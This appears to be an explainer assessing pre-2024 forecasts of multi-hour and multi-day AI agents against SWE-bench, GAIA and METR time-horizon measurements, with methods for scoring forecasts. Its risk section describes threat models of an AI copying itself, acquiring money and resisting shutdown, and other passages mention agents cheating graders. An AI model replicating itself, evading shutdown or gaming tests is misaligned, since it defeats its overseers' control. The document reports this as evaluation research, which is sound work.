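# How pre-2024 forecasts of autonomous multi-hour and multi-day AI agents have held up

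## What agents could do at the end of 2023, and who made forecasts

An AI agent is a language model, like those behind ChatGPT, that runs in a loop with tools so that it can take many steps towards a goal. The model reads an instruction, chooses an action such as running a command or opening a web page, reads the result and chooses again, until it hands in an answer or runs out of budget. In 2023 such agents failed at most errands that take a person ten minutes. That year, and in some cases earlier, forecasters, researchers and company heads gave dates by which agents would finish hours or days of skilled work without help. As of December 2026, enough of those dates have passed, and agents have improved enough, that many of the forecasts can be checked against events.

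### Agents, human time and unassisted work

An agent runs in a simple loop. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, the research group's notes on how it runs a coding test, describes a typical one. The model takes one action, sees the output, gets a reminder of how many tokens (fragments of words) it may still use, and takes the next action. The software that carries the model's commands to the computer and brings back the results is called the scaffold. Because the model keeps no memory from one call to the next, the scaffold sends it the record of the run every time. Token use therefore grows with the square of the number of calls, so ten times as many steps means about a hundred times as much text to read. The models of 2023 also had a hard limit on how much they could read at once. In the middle of that year, the larger version of GPT-4, OpenAI's best model, could take in at most 32,768 tokens,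 so the scaffold had to drop or shorten the history of a long run.

People took these agents seriously because they could handle a wide range of tasks. *Igniting Language Intelligence*, a November 2023 survey of the field, contrasts them with older agents that learned by trial and error, needed training for each task and generalised poorly to new ones. A language agent could attempt a new task from a written prompt.

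The usual measure of a task's length is human time, meaning how long a skilled person needs to do it, because this doesn't depend on which agent attempts the task. An agent's running time is a poor measure because it can vary widely between agents that perform about equally well. Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, a leaderboard for one set of 500 programming tasks, lists two models with nearly the same score in 2026, 93% and 92%, but the first took about three minutes per task and the second more than an hour. The number of steps is also a poor measure, because one agent can split a job into ten steps and another into a hundred.

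The length of a task also depends on who does it. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, from METR, a research organisation that measures what AI agents can do, uses the time needed by someone with little or no prior context, such as a new hire or a freelance contractor. An employee who already knows the project may finish a two-hour task on METR's scale much faster. A forecaster who wrote "a day's work" in 2022 without saying whose day could have meant either kind of worker.

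"Unaided" completion means that nobody intervenes between the instruction and the result. Writing the scaffold beforehand is allowed, but approving each command, choosing the agent's tools for the question at hand or pulling it out of a dead end counts as help. Mialon, Fourrier and colleagues (2023) point out in *GAIA*, a test of AI assistants, that the difference between a little help and none can look small but matter a lot in practice. A system that errs on 1% of cases still needs a person to watch over it, while one that never errs does not.

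### The AutoGPT spring

Auto-GPT was the first agent that large numbers of people tried. Toran Bruce Richards, founder of the video game company Significant Gravitas, released it on 30 March 2023, a couple of weeks after GPT-4 came out. The user typed in a name, a role and a few goals, and the program had GPT-4 split the goals into smaller tasks and work through them using web searches, files and a store of notes. By 3 April it was the top trending project on the code-sharing site GitHub, and by 12 April more than 33,000 users had starred it, according to Know Your Meme's *Auto-GPT*. BabyAGI, a similar program for managing task lists, appeared at about the same time.

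Auto-GPT was the most famous autonomous agent of 2023, but its developers promised less than the publicity did. Significant Gravitas' *Auto-GPT*, the project's description from that spring, calls the program an experiment that might not perform well in complex business settings. The developers asked users to share their results if it did. By default, the program stopped after every action and waited for the user to approve the next one. Users could approve a fixed number of commands in advance or switch on a "continuous mode" that needed no approval, but the developers did not recommend this mode because the program might run forever or do things the user would never have authorised.

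Users who let it run freely soon found that it got stuck in loops, repeated subtasks it had already done, and ran up bills, since every step required another paid call to GPT-4. Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, blamed the model's finite context window, the limited amount of text it can take in at once. Some of the trouble, however, came from errors compounding over many steps. An agent that gets each step right 95% of the time and cannot repair mistakes will finish a ten-step job about 60% of the time and a hundred-step job less than 1% of the time. Real agents can sometimes notice an error and correct it, so this is the worst case, but it shows why a model that impressed people in conversation could fail at an afternoon's work.

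### The scores of late 2023

In the autumn, measurements replaced anecdotes. Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) built *SWE-bench*, a test based on real software maintenance. They started with about 90,000 proposed code changes in 12 popular Python projects and kept those that the projects had accepted, that fixed a reported problem and that also touched the project's tests. They then kept only the changes that made at least one failing test pass, which left 2,294 problems. For each problem, the model received a description and code from the project, and had to write a correction that passed all the associated tests. The projects averaged 438,000 lines of code.

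The best model, Anthropic's Claude 2, solved 1.96% of the problems, or about 45. GPT-4 Turbo solved 1.31%, and the older ChatGPT-3.5 solved 0.17%.

These models were not agents, though people often cite the 2% as if they were. A search program picked out files that shared words with the problem description, and the model wrote one correction from those files without running any code. With room for 27,000 tokens, the search missed every file that needed editing in almost half of the cases. When Jimenez and colleagues gave Claude 2 exactly the right files, its score rose to 4.8%, and when they also cut those files down to the lines around the correct edit, it reached 5.9%. An agent that could look around the project and run the tests might have beaten 2% in October 2023. But Claude 2 still failed about 94% of the time when it was shown where to edit, so a better search alone would not have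 fixed most of its failures.

GAIA followed in November. It consists of 466 questions that are simple for people but take some legwork, each with one short answer that a computer can check. One example is the number of patients enrolled in a particular clinical trial on acne, as listed on a US government website. The person who wrote that question needed eight steps and eight minutes to answer it. Mialon and colleagues sorted the questions into three levels, roughly by the number of steps and tools, and reported these results:

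| Level | Questions | People | Average human time | GPT-4 with plugins | AutoGPT running GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 146 | 93.9% | 6.8 minutes | 30.3% | 14.4% |
| 2 | 245 | 91.8% | 10.5 minutes | 9.7% | 0.4% |
| 3 | 75 | 87.3% | 17.7 minutes | 0% | 0% |

Weighting the levels by their number of questions gives the commonly quoted scores of 92% for people and 15% for GPT-4 with plugins (add-on tools for browsing, reading files or running code). The same calculation gives AutoGPT about 5%, barely more than the 4% for GPT-4 without tools. The 15% is a generous measure of unassisted work because the researchers chose the plugins by hand for each question, which is why they call it an "oracle" estimate. AutoGPT chose its own tools, so its score is a better guide to what an agent could do alone, although Mialon and colleagues suspected that its settings for calling GPT-4 had lowered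 its score.

The best scores on both tests have since passed 90%. Claude Opus 5 scored 97% in September 2026 on a 500-problem subset of SWE-bench that human reviewers had checked, and Vals AI no longer runs the test on new models because the scores are no longer useful for comparing them. On GAIA, the best score in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) was 64.8%. By June 2026, the top entry on Hugging Face's *GAIA Leaderboard* had scored 93.36%, slightly above the human score.

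Some of that rise on the coding test is spurious. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports growing contamination, meaning that test problems have entered the models' training data. For judging forecasts, a more important limit is that the tasks were short. By Vals AI's breakdown, 455 of the 500 coding problems would take a person less than an hour, and only three would take more than four. GAIA's hardest questions averaged under 18 minutes, so even a perfect score on either test would have been weak evidence about whether an agent could complete a week's work.

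### Why days of work worried people who study risk

METR, called ARC Evals until 2023, tested abilities closer to what the forecasters had in mind. In *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks*, Kinniment, Sato and colleagues (2023) examined whether agents could acquire resources, copy themselves and adapt to obstacles in the wild, abilities they call autonomous replication and adaptation. They built four simple agents on versions of GPT-4 and Claude and tried each on 12 related tasks. The results add up to nine successes in 48 runs, all on the four easiest tasks.

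*ARC Evals new report*, the organisation's announcement of its findings, judges it highly unlikely that casual users could get these models anywhere near autonomous replication without further training. It is more cautious about what would come next, noting that the version of GPT-4 OpenAI released completed three more tasks than an earlier version, and that the quality of prompts and scaffolding made a marked difference and could still be much improved. METR later estimated, according to a table on Wikipedia, that the March 2023 version of GPT-4 had a 50% chance of completing tasks that take humans four or five minutes.

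Interest in agents that could run for days came from concern about harms that take a long chain of steps, such as developing a weapon, or an AI system copying itself to a new server, earning the money to pay for it and recovering when someone shuts it down. A system that loses track of its task after ten minutes cannot do these things, however much it knows. An agent's owner also sees less of what it does the longer it works between checks. Agents able to do days of research might also speed up AI development. Companies began to write such abilities into their safety rules. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024), for instance, describes unaided software work as a key component of the "Medium" risk level in the company's model autonomy category.

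### Who made forecasts

Members of the public assign probabilities to written questions on platforms such as Metaculus and Manifold, which combine them into a running crowd forecast. AI researchers who had published at leading conferences answered a large survey in 2023 about when machines would be able to do particular tasks. Some researchers also published their own timelines. Sceptics bet that AI would not soon write large, bug-free programs. Leaders of AI labs predicted automated researchers, and a few people in the technology industry predicted agents that would run a business.

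Forecasters in 2023 could all look at the same evidence, and it did not settle much. Those who expected rapid progress could point out that plugins had tripled GPT-4's score on GAIA's easiest questions, and that the agents in METR's study were simple ones that nobody had yet tried hard to improve. Doubters could point to the scores of zero on GAIA's hardest questions (Level 3), and to the way small errors pile up over a long job. Much of the disagreement was about whether getting stuck in loops and losing track of the task were temporary faults of the first scaffolds and models or a lasting weakness of language models.

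A forecast about AI agents is only as good as its resolution criteria, the written conditions that decide how a question or bet comes out. Manifold's *Will AutoGPT-style AI Agents mostly work before the end of 2024?* had loose criteria. Its wording places it in 2024, too late to count as a pre-2024 forecast, but the problem is typical. The question's creator planned to try the agents personally and consider whether their use had become common, and told a trader that the verdict would be "fundamentally a subjective assessment". Late that year, o1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking came out, both of which reason at length before they answer. The creator thought these models had largely fixed the flaw in such agents, noted that few people seemed to use such tools outside coding, and leaned towards resolving the question at 50% or 75%. Another user replied that o1 was not an AutoGPT-style agent at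 all, since it thinks for a while and then gives a single output.

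## How to turn a forecast into a claim that can be scored

Disputes like the one over Manifold's AutoGPT question are not new. Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, looked for the track record of forecasts made ten or more years ahead, and learned little because so many were too vague to check. A 1977 forecast that American cars would average 27 to 29 miles per gallon in 2000 is easy to score, but a 1964 forecast that reliable weather forecasts would be in use between 1972 and 1988 is not, because nobody specified how accurate a reliable forecast has to be. A forecast that AI agents will do "a day's work" by 2026 falls between the two, because it gives a date and a rough task length but no standard of success. A scorer can make many forecasts of this kind scorable by filling in the missing details, but has to do so before looking at what happened.

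### The wording and its date

The scorer starts with the forecast's original text and publication date. A later summary may turn "I expect" into "will" or drop a condition. The date determines whether the forecast counts as pre-2024 and what the forecaster could have known. A forecast from February 2023, for example, was written before GPT-4 was released that March.

Crowd forecasts change from day to day, so the scorer has to choose one day, such as the last of 2023, and use the crowd's figure from that day for every question. The scorer also has to convert phrases like "within three years" into calendar dates. Metaculus' *Question Approval Checklist* likewise requires question writers to give an exact day and avoid phrases like "in this century".

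### The task and the standard of success

Next, the scorer looks in the forecast for the kind of task, how long it takes a human, the success rate, the help allowed, and whether a single success is enough.

A task here means one connected piece of work. METR points out that a thousand one-hour maths problems do not make a 1,000-hour task, because a thousand people could solve them in parallel. Debugging a complicated system can be a long task if each repair exposes a new fault. An agent that runs for a week is therefore weak evidence for a forecast about week-long tasks until someone checks what it was doing. The kind of work also matters. METR (2026) estimates that time horizons for vision-based computer use are 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software and research tasks.

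The success rate is the detail forecasters most easily leave out, and omitting it can shift the forecast's date by more than a year. METR put the 50% time horizon of Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model from February 2026, at about 12 hours, and its 80% horizon at 1 hour 10 minutes. The first is about ten times the second, or a little over three doublings. If horizons double every five months, readers who assume 50% and readers who assume 80% will get dates about 17 months apart from the same forecast.

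A model may also succeed every time on some tasks at its 50% horizon and fail every time on others. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at about a third and had mixed results on the rest. A company could film a demonstration using only the tasks that GPT-5 always solves. One documented success can satisfy a forecast that some system "will have done" a thing, but a forecast that agents will take over a kind of work requires reliable performance. Picking the best of ten attempts also counts as human help, even if the person never touches the keyboard during any of them.

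An outcome can match the wording of a forecast without being what the forecast was meant to predict. Parallel Forecast's *Best practices for question writing* gives the example of a question about deaths in a South China Sea incident. A warship could settle the question by accidentally running over a fishing boat. Similarly, an AI agent could pass a test by exploiting a flaw in the scoring program. METR has human reviewers check suspicious runs for this.

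Metaculus' *Question writing and submission guidelines* recommends the Clairvoyance Test, which the psychologist Philip Tetlock devised. A forecast passes if someone who sees the future perfectly could say for certain whether its criteria came true. "Agents will be as good as a junior employee by 2026" fails, while "Before 1 January 2026, an agent will complete, without help, at least half of a named set of tasks that take professionals eight hours" passes or comes close.

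### Medians, deadlines, goals and possibilities

Dates in forecasts can mean quite different things, and a scorer who treats them all alike will be unfair to somebody.

A median date is the date by which the forecaster thinks the event has a 50% chance of having happened. A good forecaster's median dates should pass without the event about half the time, so one miss is only weak evidence of poor forecasting. A deadline, such as "by the end of 2025", sets only a latest date, so it is still correct if the event happens two years earlier. A sceptic's "not before 2029" sets only an earliest date. A goal is what a company is trying to do, and missing it counts as a failed forecast only if the speaker also said that success was likely.

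"Could" is the hardest word to score. If someone said in 2023 that agents could do a week's work by 2025, the absence of such agents in 2025 wouldn't prove them wrong. Muehlhauser notes that words such as "possibly" and "likely" can stand for very different degrees of confidence, so the scorer should not turn "could" into a number without saying so.

For comparison, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) revisits a forecast that includes nearly everything needed to score it. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, who has since joined METR, predicted what the longest 50% horizon on METR's software tasks would be at the end of that year. Her median was 24 hours, her 20th percentile about 15 hours and her 80th percentile about 40. The forecast specifies the test, the success rate and the date, and its percentiles show how surprised she would be by a given result.

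### The yardstick and the five verdicts

The scorer has to choose a measure before looking at the result because credible measures disagree. *WeirdML Time Horizons* estimates horizons on a set of unusual machine-learning problems, using a language model's guesses of how long people would need. OpenAI's o4-mini passed eight hours on that scale in April 2025, but no model did so on METR's scale before February 2026. Someone who forecast eight-hour tasks for the spring of 2025 was therefore right or about ten months too early, depending on the measure.

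The gap between tests and ordinary work is wider. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares time horizons projected from benchmarks with those OpenAI and Google report for internal work. At 80% success, the projections are 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, or roughly two years at five months each, and longer if, as Naam argues, the internal horizons are also growing more slowly. The forecast's wording should determine which evidence is used to score it. "Will pass tests that take a professional a day" can be scored with a benchmark, whereas "will do a software engineer's job" requires field evidence.

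The measurements used to score a forecast can also be revised later. METR (2026) issued new estimates in January 2026 from a larger set of tasks, which raised GPT-5's 50% horizon from 138 minutes to 214. A forecast of three-hour tasks by August 2025 looked wrong under the old estimates and right under the new ones. The scorer should name the version of the estimates and use it for every forecast.

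The error on a measured time horizon is often a factor of two in either direction, which is about one doubling, or four to seven months of progress. A forecast that misses by less than half a year is therefore hard to distinguish from a correct one, so half a year is a reasonable margin.

| Verdict | When it applies |
|---|---|
| Too early | The date passed more than half a year before the capability arrived, or passed that long ago and the capability is still missing |
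| Too late | The capability arrived more than half a year before a median date or a "not before" date |
| On time | The capability arrived within half a year of the date or, for a deadline, at any earlier time |
| Still open | The capability has not arrived, and the date lies ahead or passed less than half a year ago |
| Not scorable | Reasonable readings of the words lead to different verdicts |

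As Muehlhauser says, a vague forecast can still be scored if every reasonable reading of it came true, or if every one failed. For example, "agents will handle long tasks by 2030" is vague, but if agents pass every plausible meaning of "long" by then, the forecast came true whichever meaning its author intended. Careful wording doesn't guarantee that a forecast can be scored, either. In *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026) estimate that Metaculus has had to annul about 8% of its questions.

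### Scoring a probability

If a forecaster gave a probability, the scorer can measure how far off it was. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, proposed the usual measure while working at the US Weather Bureau. He wanted a score that forecasters could not improve by saying something other than what they believed. For a yes-or-no question, the Brier score is

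(p − o)²

where p is the stated probability and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. The scorer averages this over all the questions. Zero is perfect, 1 is the worst possible, and a forecaster who always says 50% gets 0.25.

Brier's own version also adds the squared error on the "no" side, which doubles every score, so his scale runs from 0 to 2. His ten example forecasts of rain scored 0.19 (0.095 on the modern scale). It rained on three of the ten occasions, so someone with no skill who had said 30% every time would have scored 0.42 (0.21).

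The score rewards honesty for a simple reason. Suppose a forecaster believes that the probability is q but announces p. The score to expect is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The forecaster cannot control the last term, and (p − q)² is smallest, at zero, when the announced probability equals the forecaster's real belief.

In 2022, two hypothetical forecasters estimated the probability that some model would reach an eight-hour horizon on METR's tasks by 1 March 2026. One said 10% and the other 60%. Claude Opus 4.6 reached it in February 2026, so their Brier scores are 0.81 and 0.16, where lower is better. If no model had reached it by the deadline, they would have scored 0.01 and 0.36.

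Ten questions are too few to show which of two forecasters is better. Bosse and colleagues note that each question has only one outcome, so it takes many questions to tell a well-calibrated 70% forecast from a poorer 60% one. If the true probability is 70%, the better forecaster's Brier score (lower is better) is lower by an average of only 0.01 per question, but on any single question it is either 0.07 lower or 0.13 higher. It takes about 340 independent questions before the average advantage is twice its standard error. No pre-2024 forecaster left that many independent forecasts about agents, so a Brier score in this field shows how a few forecasts turned out but is weak evidence of skill.

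A score also needs a baseline. Bosse and colleagues had AI models forecast 1,499 questions about current affairs, of which 29% came out "yes". Anyone who answered 29% every time would have scored 0.21, so the better score of 0.134 from Google's Gemini 3 Pro shows that its forecasts contained information about the individual questions. Forecasts about agents have no comparable set of past cases from which to calculate a base rate. Where data exist, Muehlhauser suggests using a simple extrapolation of the existing trend instead, which for agents means using doubling times.

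### Scoring a date

A median date can't earn a good Brier score or a bad one, since 50% scores 0.25 whatever happens. The scorer can convert the date into a rate of progress instead:

implied doubling time = months from start to forecast date ÷ log₂(target length ÷ starting length)

METR first estimated that GPT-4, released in March 2023, had a 50% horizon of 5.4 minutes. If we round that to five minutes, the horizon had to grow 96-fold to reach eight hours, which takes about 6.6 doublings. METR's long-run trend, fitted to models from 2019 to 2025, has a doubling time of about seven months. At that pace, 6.6 doublings take 46 months and end in January 2027.

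Models reached the eight-hour mark about a year sooner. METR put GPT-5.2, from December 2025, at about six and a half hours, and Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, at about 12. Reaching eight hours therefore took 33 to 35 months from March 2023, or one doubling every 5.0 to 5.3 months. The table applies the same calculation to four hypothetical forecasts made in March 2023, each giving a median date for the eight-hour mark.

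| Median date | Months from March 2023 | Implied doubling time | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | 21 | 3.2 months | Too early |
| June 2026 | 39 | 5.9 months | On time |
| January 2027 | 46 | 7.0 months | Too late |
| March 2030 | 84 | 12.8 months | Too late |

Converting each forecast to months per doubling of task length puts forecasts about different lengths on one scale. Reaching 40-hour tasks takes 8.9 doublings from GPT-4, so a median date of March 2030 implies 9.4 months per doubling. The same date for eight-hour tasks implies slower progress, at 12.8 months per doubling.

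The measured doubling time depends somewhat on the starting point. METR's January 2026 update lowered its estimate of GPT-4's time horizon to 3.5 minutes, which raises the number of doublings to 7.1 and puts the doubling time between 4.6 and 4.9 months. Fitting a line through all the leading models since 2023, instead of using only two endpoints, gives 131 days, or 4.3 months. The scorer can use either method but has to apply the same one to the forecast and the outcome.

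The date when models passed eight hours is less certain than the pace of doubling. Cotra gives the 95% confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6 as 5.3 to 66 hours, so the model may have been below eight. When METR (2026) checked its modelling choices, its estimate of just under 12 hours fell to 7 hours 11 minutes without publicly available tasks, or to 7 hours 38 minutes after one correction for noise in the human times. On either figure, the crossing moves to the next candidate, Claude Mythos Preview, in April 2026. METR put that model at 16 hours or more, which would still be above eight after a 40% cut. The wait would then be 37 months, or 5.6 months per doubling, and the verdicts in the table would stay the same. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reworked METR's data and similarly found that doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variant,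 while a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3.

Forecasts about long tasks are also hard to score because the measurements are unreliable. If time horizons double every five months from GPT-4's, they will reach 40 hours in late 2026, but METR considers its measurements above 16 hours unreliable. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, add that the capabilities are getting harder to measure. A missing measurement doesn't prove that agents can't do such tasks, so the scorer has to look for other evidence or leave the forecast open.

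The seven-month trend is also a baseline that no pre-2024 forecaster had, because METR published it in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), more than a year after the last of those forecasts. It is fair to ask whether a forecaster did better than the trend would have, but not to blame anyone for not using it.

### How scoring goes wrong

People remember striking forecasts, so the scorer has to choose the platforms, surveys and authors first and then score every relevant forecast each produced, including the dull ones and those that came true because they were easy. Muehlhauser noticed that writers who think long-range forecasting works list a few old predictions that look prescient, while skeptics list a few that failed badly. Either list is easy to compile for AI agents.

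People may also be tempted to adjust a criterion once they know the result. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, describes a 2016 bet about whether restaurants would be selling cultured meat for under $100. Near the end of 2021 it was unclear who had won, because the terms did not define a restaurant or "regularly" selling something, and an arbiter had to decide. That was fair, since the terms had a real gap and the arbiter was neutral. By contrast, a sceptic changes the criterion by deciding, after agents pass a test, that the test never measured real work, and so does an enthusiast who decides after a missed deadline that an impressive demonstration was enough. Such objections may be correct, but each amounts to a new forecast with a new date. Metaculus strongly discourages changes after a question opens, and its staff decide the outcome instead of the question's author.

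An open forecast should not be counted as a failed one. A median date of 2030 has not failed just because agents fall short in 2026. Cotra wrote in March 2026 that her January forecast already felt much too conservative, and she may well be right, but the 12-hour figure she was reacting to was still below her 20th percentile for December. A less obvious mistake is to count only settled forecasts. In 2026, a median date of 2030 can turn out too late, if the capability has already arrived, but it can't yet turn out too early. Leaving out open forecasts therefore makes forecasters with distant dates look more prone to underestimating progress than they were.

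Counting one event as many hits inflates a record most of all. A single model release can settle a question on eight-hour tasks, another on ten-hour tasks and a bet between two researchers. Bosse and colleagues want outcomes to be as uncorrelated as possible so that nobody gains too much from one piece of luck. The usual formula for the effective number of independent forecasts is n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)r), where n is the number of forecasts and r is the correlation between their outcomes. Ten forecasts with a correlation of 0.8 are worth about 1.2 independent ones. Likewise, if ten forecasters all missed because one expected breakthrough came late, that counts as one shared mistake.

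## Measured task horizons, 2024 to 2026

METR's time horizons are the main record of how agents have improved at long tasks, so most judgments of pre-2024 forecasts depend on how METR produces them. METR published its method in March 2025, measured models going back to GPT-2, and re-estimated many of them on a larger set of tasks in January 2026. Its estimates range from about four minutes for GPT-4 to at least 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview, from April 2026. These estimates are better evidence of how fast agents have improved than of exactly how long a task any one agent can do.

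### How METR turns test runs into a horizon

METR starts with tasks that a computer can grade. According to Epoch AI's guide *METR Time Horizons*, they come from RE-Bench, HCAST and SWAA. RE-Bench covers machine learning research engineering, HCAST is a broader set of hard software problems, and SWAA consists of small jobs operating computer programs. Most of the tasks are in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity. The instructions define success clearly enough that someone who has never seen the project can do the work.

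METR then works out how long each task takes a person. It hires contractors, whom it calls baseliners, generally gives them the same instructions and tools as the agents, and asks them to finish as quickly as possible. They have about five years of relevant experience on average, and most attended a university in the world's top 100. A task's human time is the geometric mean of the successful attempts, which gives very slow attempts less weight than an ordinary average does. If one contractor takes an hour and another takes four, the geometric mean is two hours and the ordinary average is two and a half. Where METR lacks reliable times from contractors, it uses an expert's estimate or the time a tester needed while checking the task.

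METR's staff choose a scaffold for the agent and try it on a small practice set to remove failures unrelated to the model's ability. They then run the agent six times on each task in a separate test set. (Epoch AI's guide gives about eight runs.) The agent works until it finishes or reaches a limit on tokens and time. Afterwards the staff look for runs in which the agent cheated the grading program, and several people review any they find. The runs should take about a day, but with breakdowns and reviews an evaluation usually takes at least one to two weeks.

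The last step is to fit a logistic curve, an S-shaped line that falls from near 100% success on very short tasks towards zero on very long ones:

P(success) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(α − β log₂ t))

Here t is the time the task takes a human, α is the agent's ability, and β is how quickly its success rate falls as tasks get longer. The 50% horizon is the value of t at which the curve crosses 50%, where log₂ t = α ÷ β. The curve crosses 80% where the odds of success are four to one, so α − β log₂ t = ln 4.

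METR's horizons for Claude Opus 4.6, about 12 hours at 50% and 1 hour 10 minutes at 80%, are 3.4 doublings apart. This implies that β, the slope of the fitted curve, is about 0.41, so each doubling of a task's length cuts the agent's odds of success by about a third. On this curve, its chance of success is 50% on a 12-hour task, about 40% on a 24-hour task and about 33% on a 40-hour one. The agent should therefore still complete some tasks much longer than its 12-hour horizon.

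METR also reports a 95% confidence interval for each horizon. To calculate it, METR draws random samples from its task families, tasks and runs, refits the curve to each sample, and takes the range covering the middle 95% of the results.

### The series from GPT-4 to Claude Mythos Preview

METR's first set of estimates, Time Horizon 1, uses 170 tasks. Time Horizon 1.1, from January 2026, uses 228. METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and updated 53, mostly because instructions were confusing, graders had errors or agents could easily cheat. The table shows 50% horizons from both versions, with 95% intervals in brackets.

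| Model | Released | Time Horizon 1 | Time Horizon 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 5.4 min (2.5–10.3 min) | 3.5 min (1.6–6.9 min) |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 56 min (28–94 min) | 60 min (32–106 min) |
| o3 | April 2025 | 1 h 34 min (48 min–2 h 45 min) | 2 h 1 min (1 h 14 min–3 h 21 min) |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 2 h 18 min (1 h 8 min–4 h 41 min) | 3 h 34 min (1 h 57 min–8 h) |
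| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 4 h 49 min (1 h 50 min–21 h 8 min) | 5 h 20 min (2 h 50 min–12 h 9 min) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | – | about 12 h (5.3–66 h) |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | – | at least 16 h |

These figures shift a little each time METR reruns its analysis. METR announced a time horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes for GPT-5. In *tdko's Shortform*, tdo (2025) compared this with 1 hour 50 minutes for the previous leader, xAI's Grok 4, and noted that GPT-5's 80% horizon was only 25 minutes, up from 20. The estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 changed more. METR first put it at 14.5 hours in February 2026, then in March found a mistake in its regularization, a penalty that keeps a fitted curve from taking extreme shapes. According to METR, the correction lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20%, and that of Claude Opus 4.6 to about 12 hours. It changed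 the estimates for earlier models less. The January figures for the models of 2025 predate the correction, so they may be slightly too long.

The uncertainty intervals matter more than these corrections for scoring forecasts. GPT-5's interval runs from about two to eight hours. A forecast that agents would manage four-hour tasks by August 2025 would be slightly too early by METR's best estimate, but still consistent with the data.

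The 80% horizons, which matter to anyone who needs dependable agents, did not rise with the 50% horizons in late 2025. METR's 50% horizon for Claude Opus 4.5 was 4 hours 49 minutes, well above the 2 hours 53 minutes for OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, but Opus 4.5's 80% horizon was lower, at 27 minutes against 32. This is partly due to the curve METR fits to the results. The curve has only two parameters, so if an agent solves more of the very long tasks, the whole curve gets flatter and can cross 80% at a shorter task length. METR acknowledges that the two horizons are not fully independent estimates and that a more flexible curve would be better. A flat 80% horizon over a few months is therefore weak evidence that agents had stopped becoming more reliable.

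METR measures only some models, and it lists Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 among recent ones without a horizon. It also publishes a figure only after a model is public. The first model METR measured above a given task length may therefore not have been the first to reach it, which can make an early forecast look slightly worse than it was.

### The doubling time, from seven months to under four

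METR estimates the pace of progress by fitting a straight line to the logarithm of each leading model's 50% horizon, plotted against release date. The slope gives the doubling time, which was about seven months for 2019 to 2025 in the original paper. METR's later comparison of the two task sets gives 196 days, about six and a half months, for the whole period on both sets. But METR did not retest the oldest models on the new tasks, so both calculations use the same early data points.

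The two versions disagree about recent progress:

| Models included | Time Horizon 1 | Time Horizon 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| All since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days |
| Since 2023 | 165 days (129–211) | 131 days (107–161) |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

Progress was faster after 2023 than before on both the old and new task suites, so the new suite does not fully explain the acceleration. It did make the acceleration look larger, because it lowered the estimates for earlier models (two versions of GPT-4, by 35% and 57%) and raised them for later ones (GPT-5 by 55% and Claude Opus 4.5 by 11%). METR thinks the added tasks probably come from a slightly different distribution of difficulty. It also switched to a different program for running the tests, which made little difference.

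The latest estimate of the doubling time is 3.6 months, from the update that Kinniment and colleagues published for METR on 20 November 2026. Horizons that double every seven months grow a little over threefold in a year. They grow about sevenfold if they double every 4.3 months, the Time Horizon 1.1 figure for models since 2023, and about tenfold if they double every 3.6 months.

Whether AI agents have already reached week-long tasks depends on the doubling time used. Starting from 12 hours in February 2026, the time horizon would reach 40 hours in February 2027 with a seven-month doubling time, in September 2026 with 4.3 months, and in August 2026 with 3.6 months. The starting estimate has an interval of 5 to 66 hours, so these extrapolations cannot replace a measurement.

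### Why the original tasks ran out

Good tasks are expensive to make. Thomas Kwa, the first author of METR's original paper, explained in a comment on abstractapplic's *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor* (2025) that measuring a time horizon takes a lot of data. The team had made roughly the fewest tasks that would still give acceptable error bars, and had already spent more than $150,000. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) notes that most of the tasks took contractors eight hours or less. That was long enough in March 2025, when the best model had a horizon of about an hour.

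METR's task suite soon lacked long enough tasks. To find the length at which an agent succeeds half the time, METR needs plenty of tasks both shorter and longer than that, including many that the agent fails. Once an agent solves most of the longest tasks, the estimated length lies at the edge of the data or beyond it, and depends on the assumed shape of the curve relating success rate to task length.

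Only 14 of METR's original 170 tasks took a person eight hours or more. Time Horizon 1.1 raised that number to 31, which narrowed the interval around Claude Opus 4.5's estimated horizon, lowering its upper limit from 4.4 to 2.3 times the best estimate. But METR had measured human times for only five of the 31 tasks and estimated the other 26, so the longest horizons depend most on estimated human times.

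The data were thin even in the middle of the range. *How to game the METR plot* (shash42, 2025) pointed out that all of 2025's progress was in the one-to-four-hour range, where METR had only 14 tasks, and that the topics of these tasks were public. Many were cybersecurity exercises. A laboratory that trained a model on similar exercises could, even by accident, lengthen the model's measured horizon without making it better at other long work. The reply was that the case for exponential growth also rests on the six years before 2025 and on similar trends in other sets of tasks. This supports the long-run trend but does little to support the figure for any single model.

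By February 2026, the suite had few tasks left that the best models could not solve. Cotra counted 19 software engineering tasks that METR estimated would take a person more than eight hours. Claude Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time and four of them reliably. METR added its warning about measurements above 16 hours in May, when it published the figure for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview.

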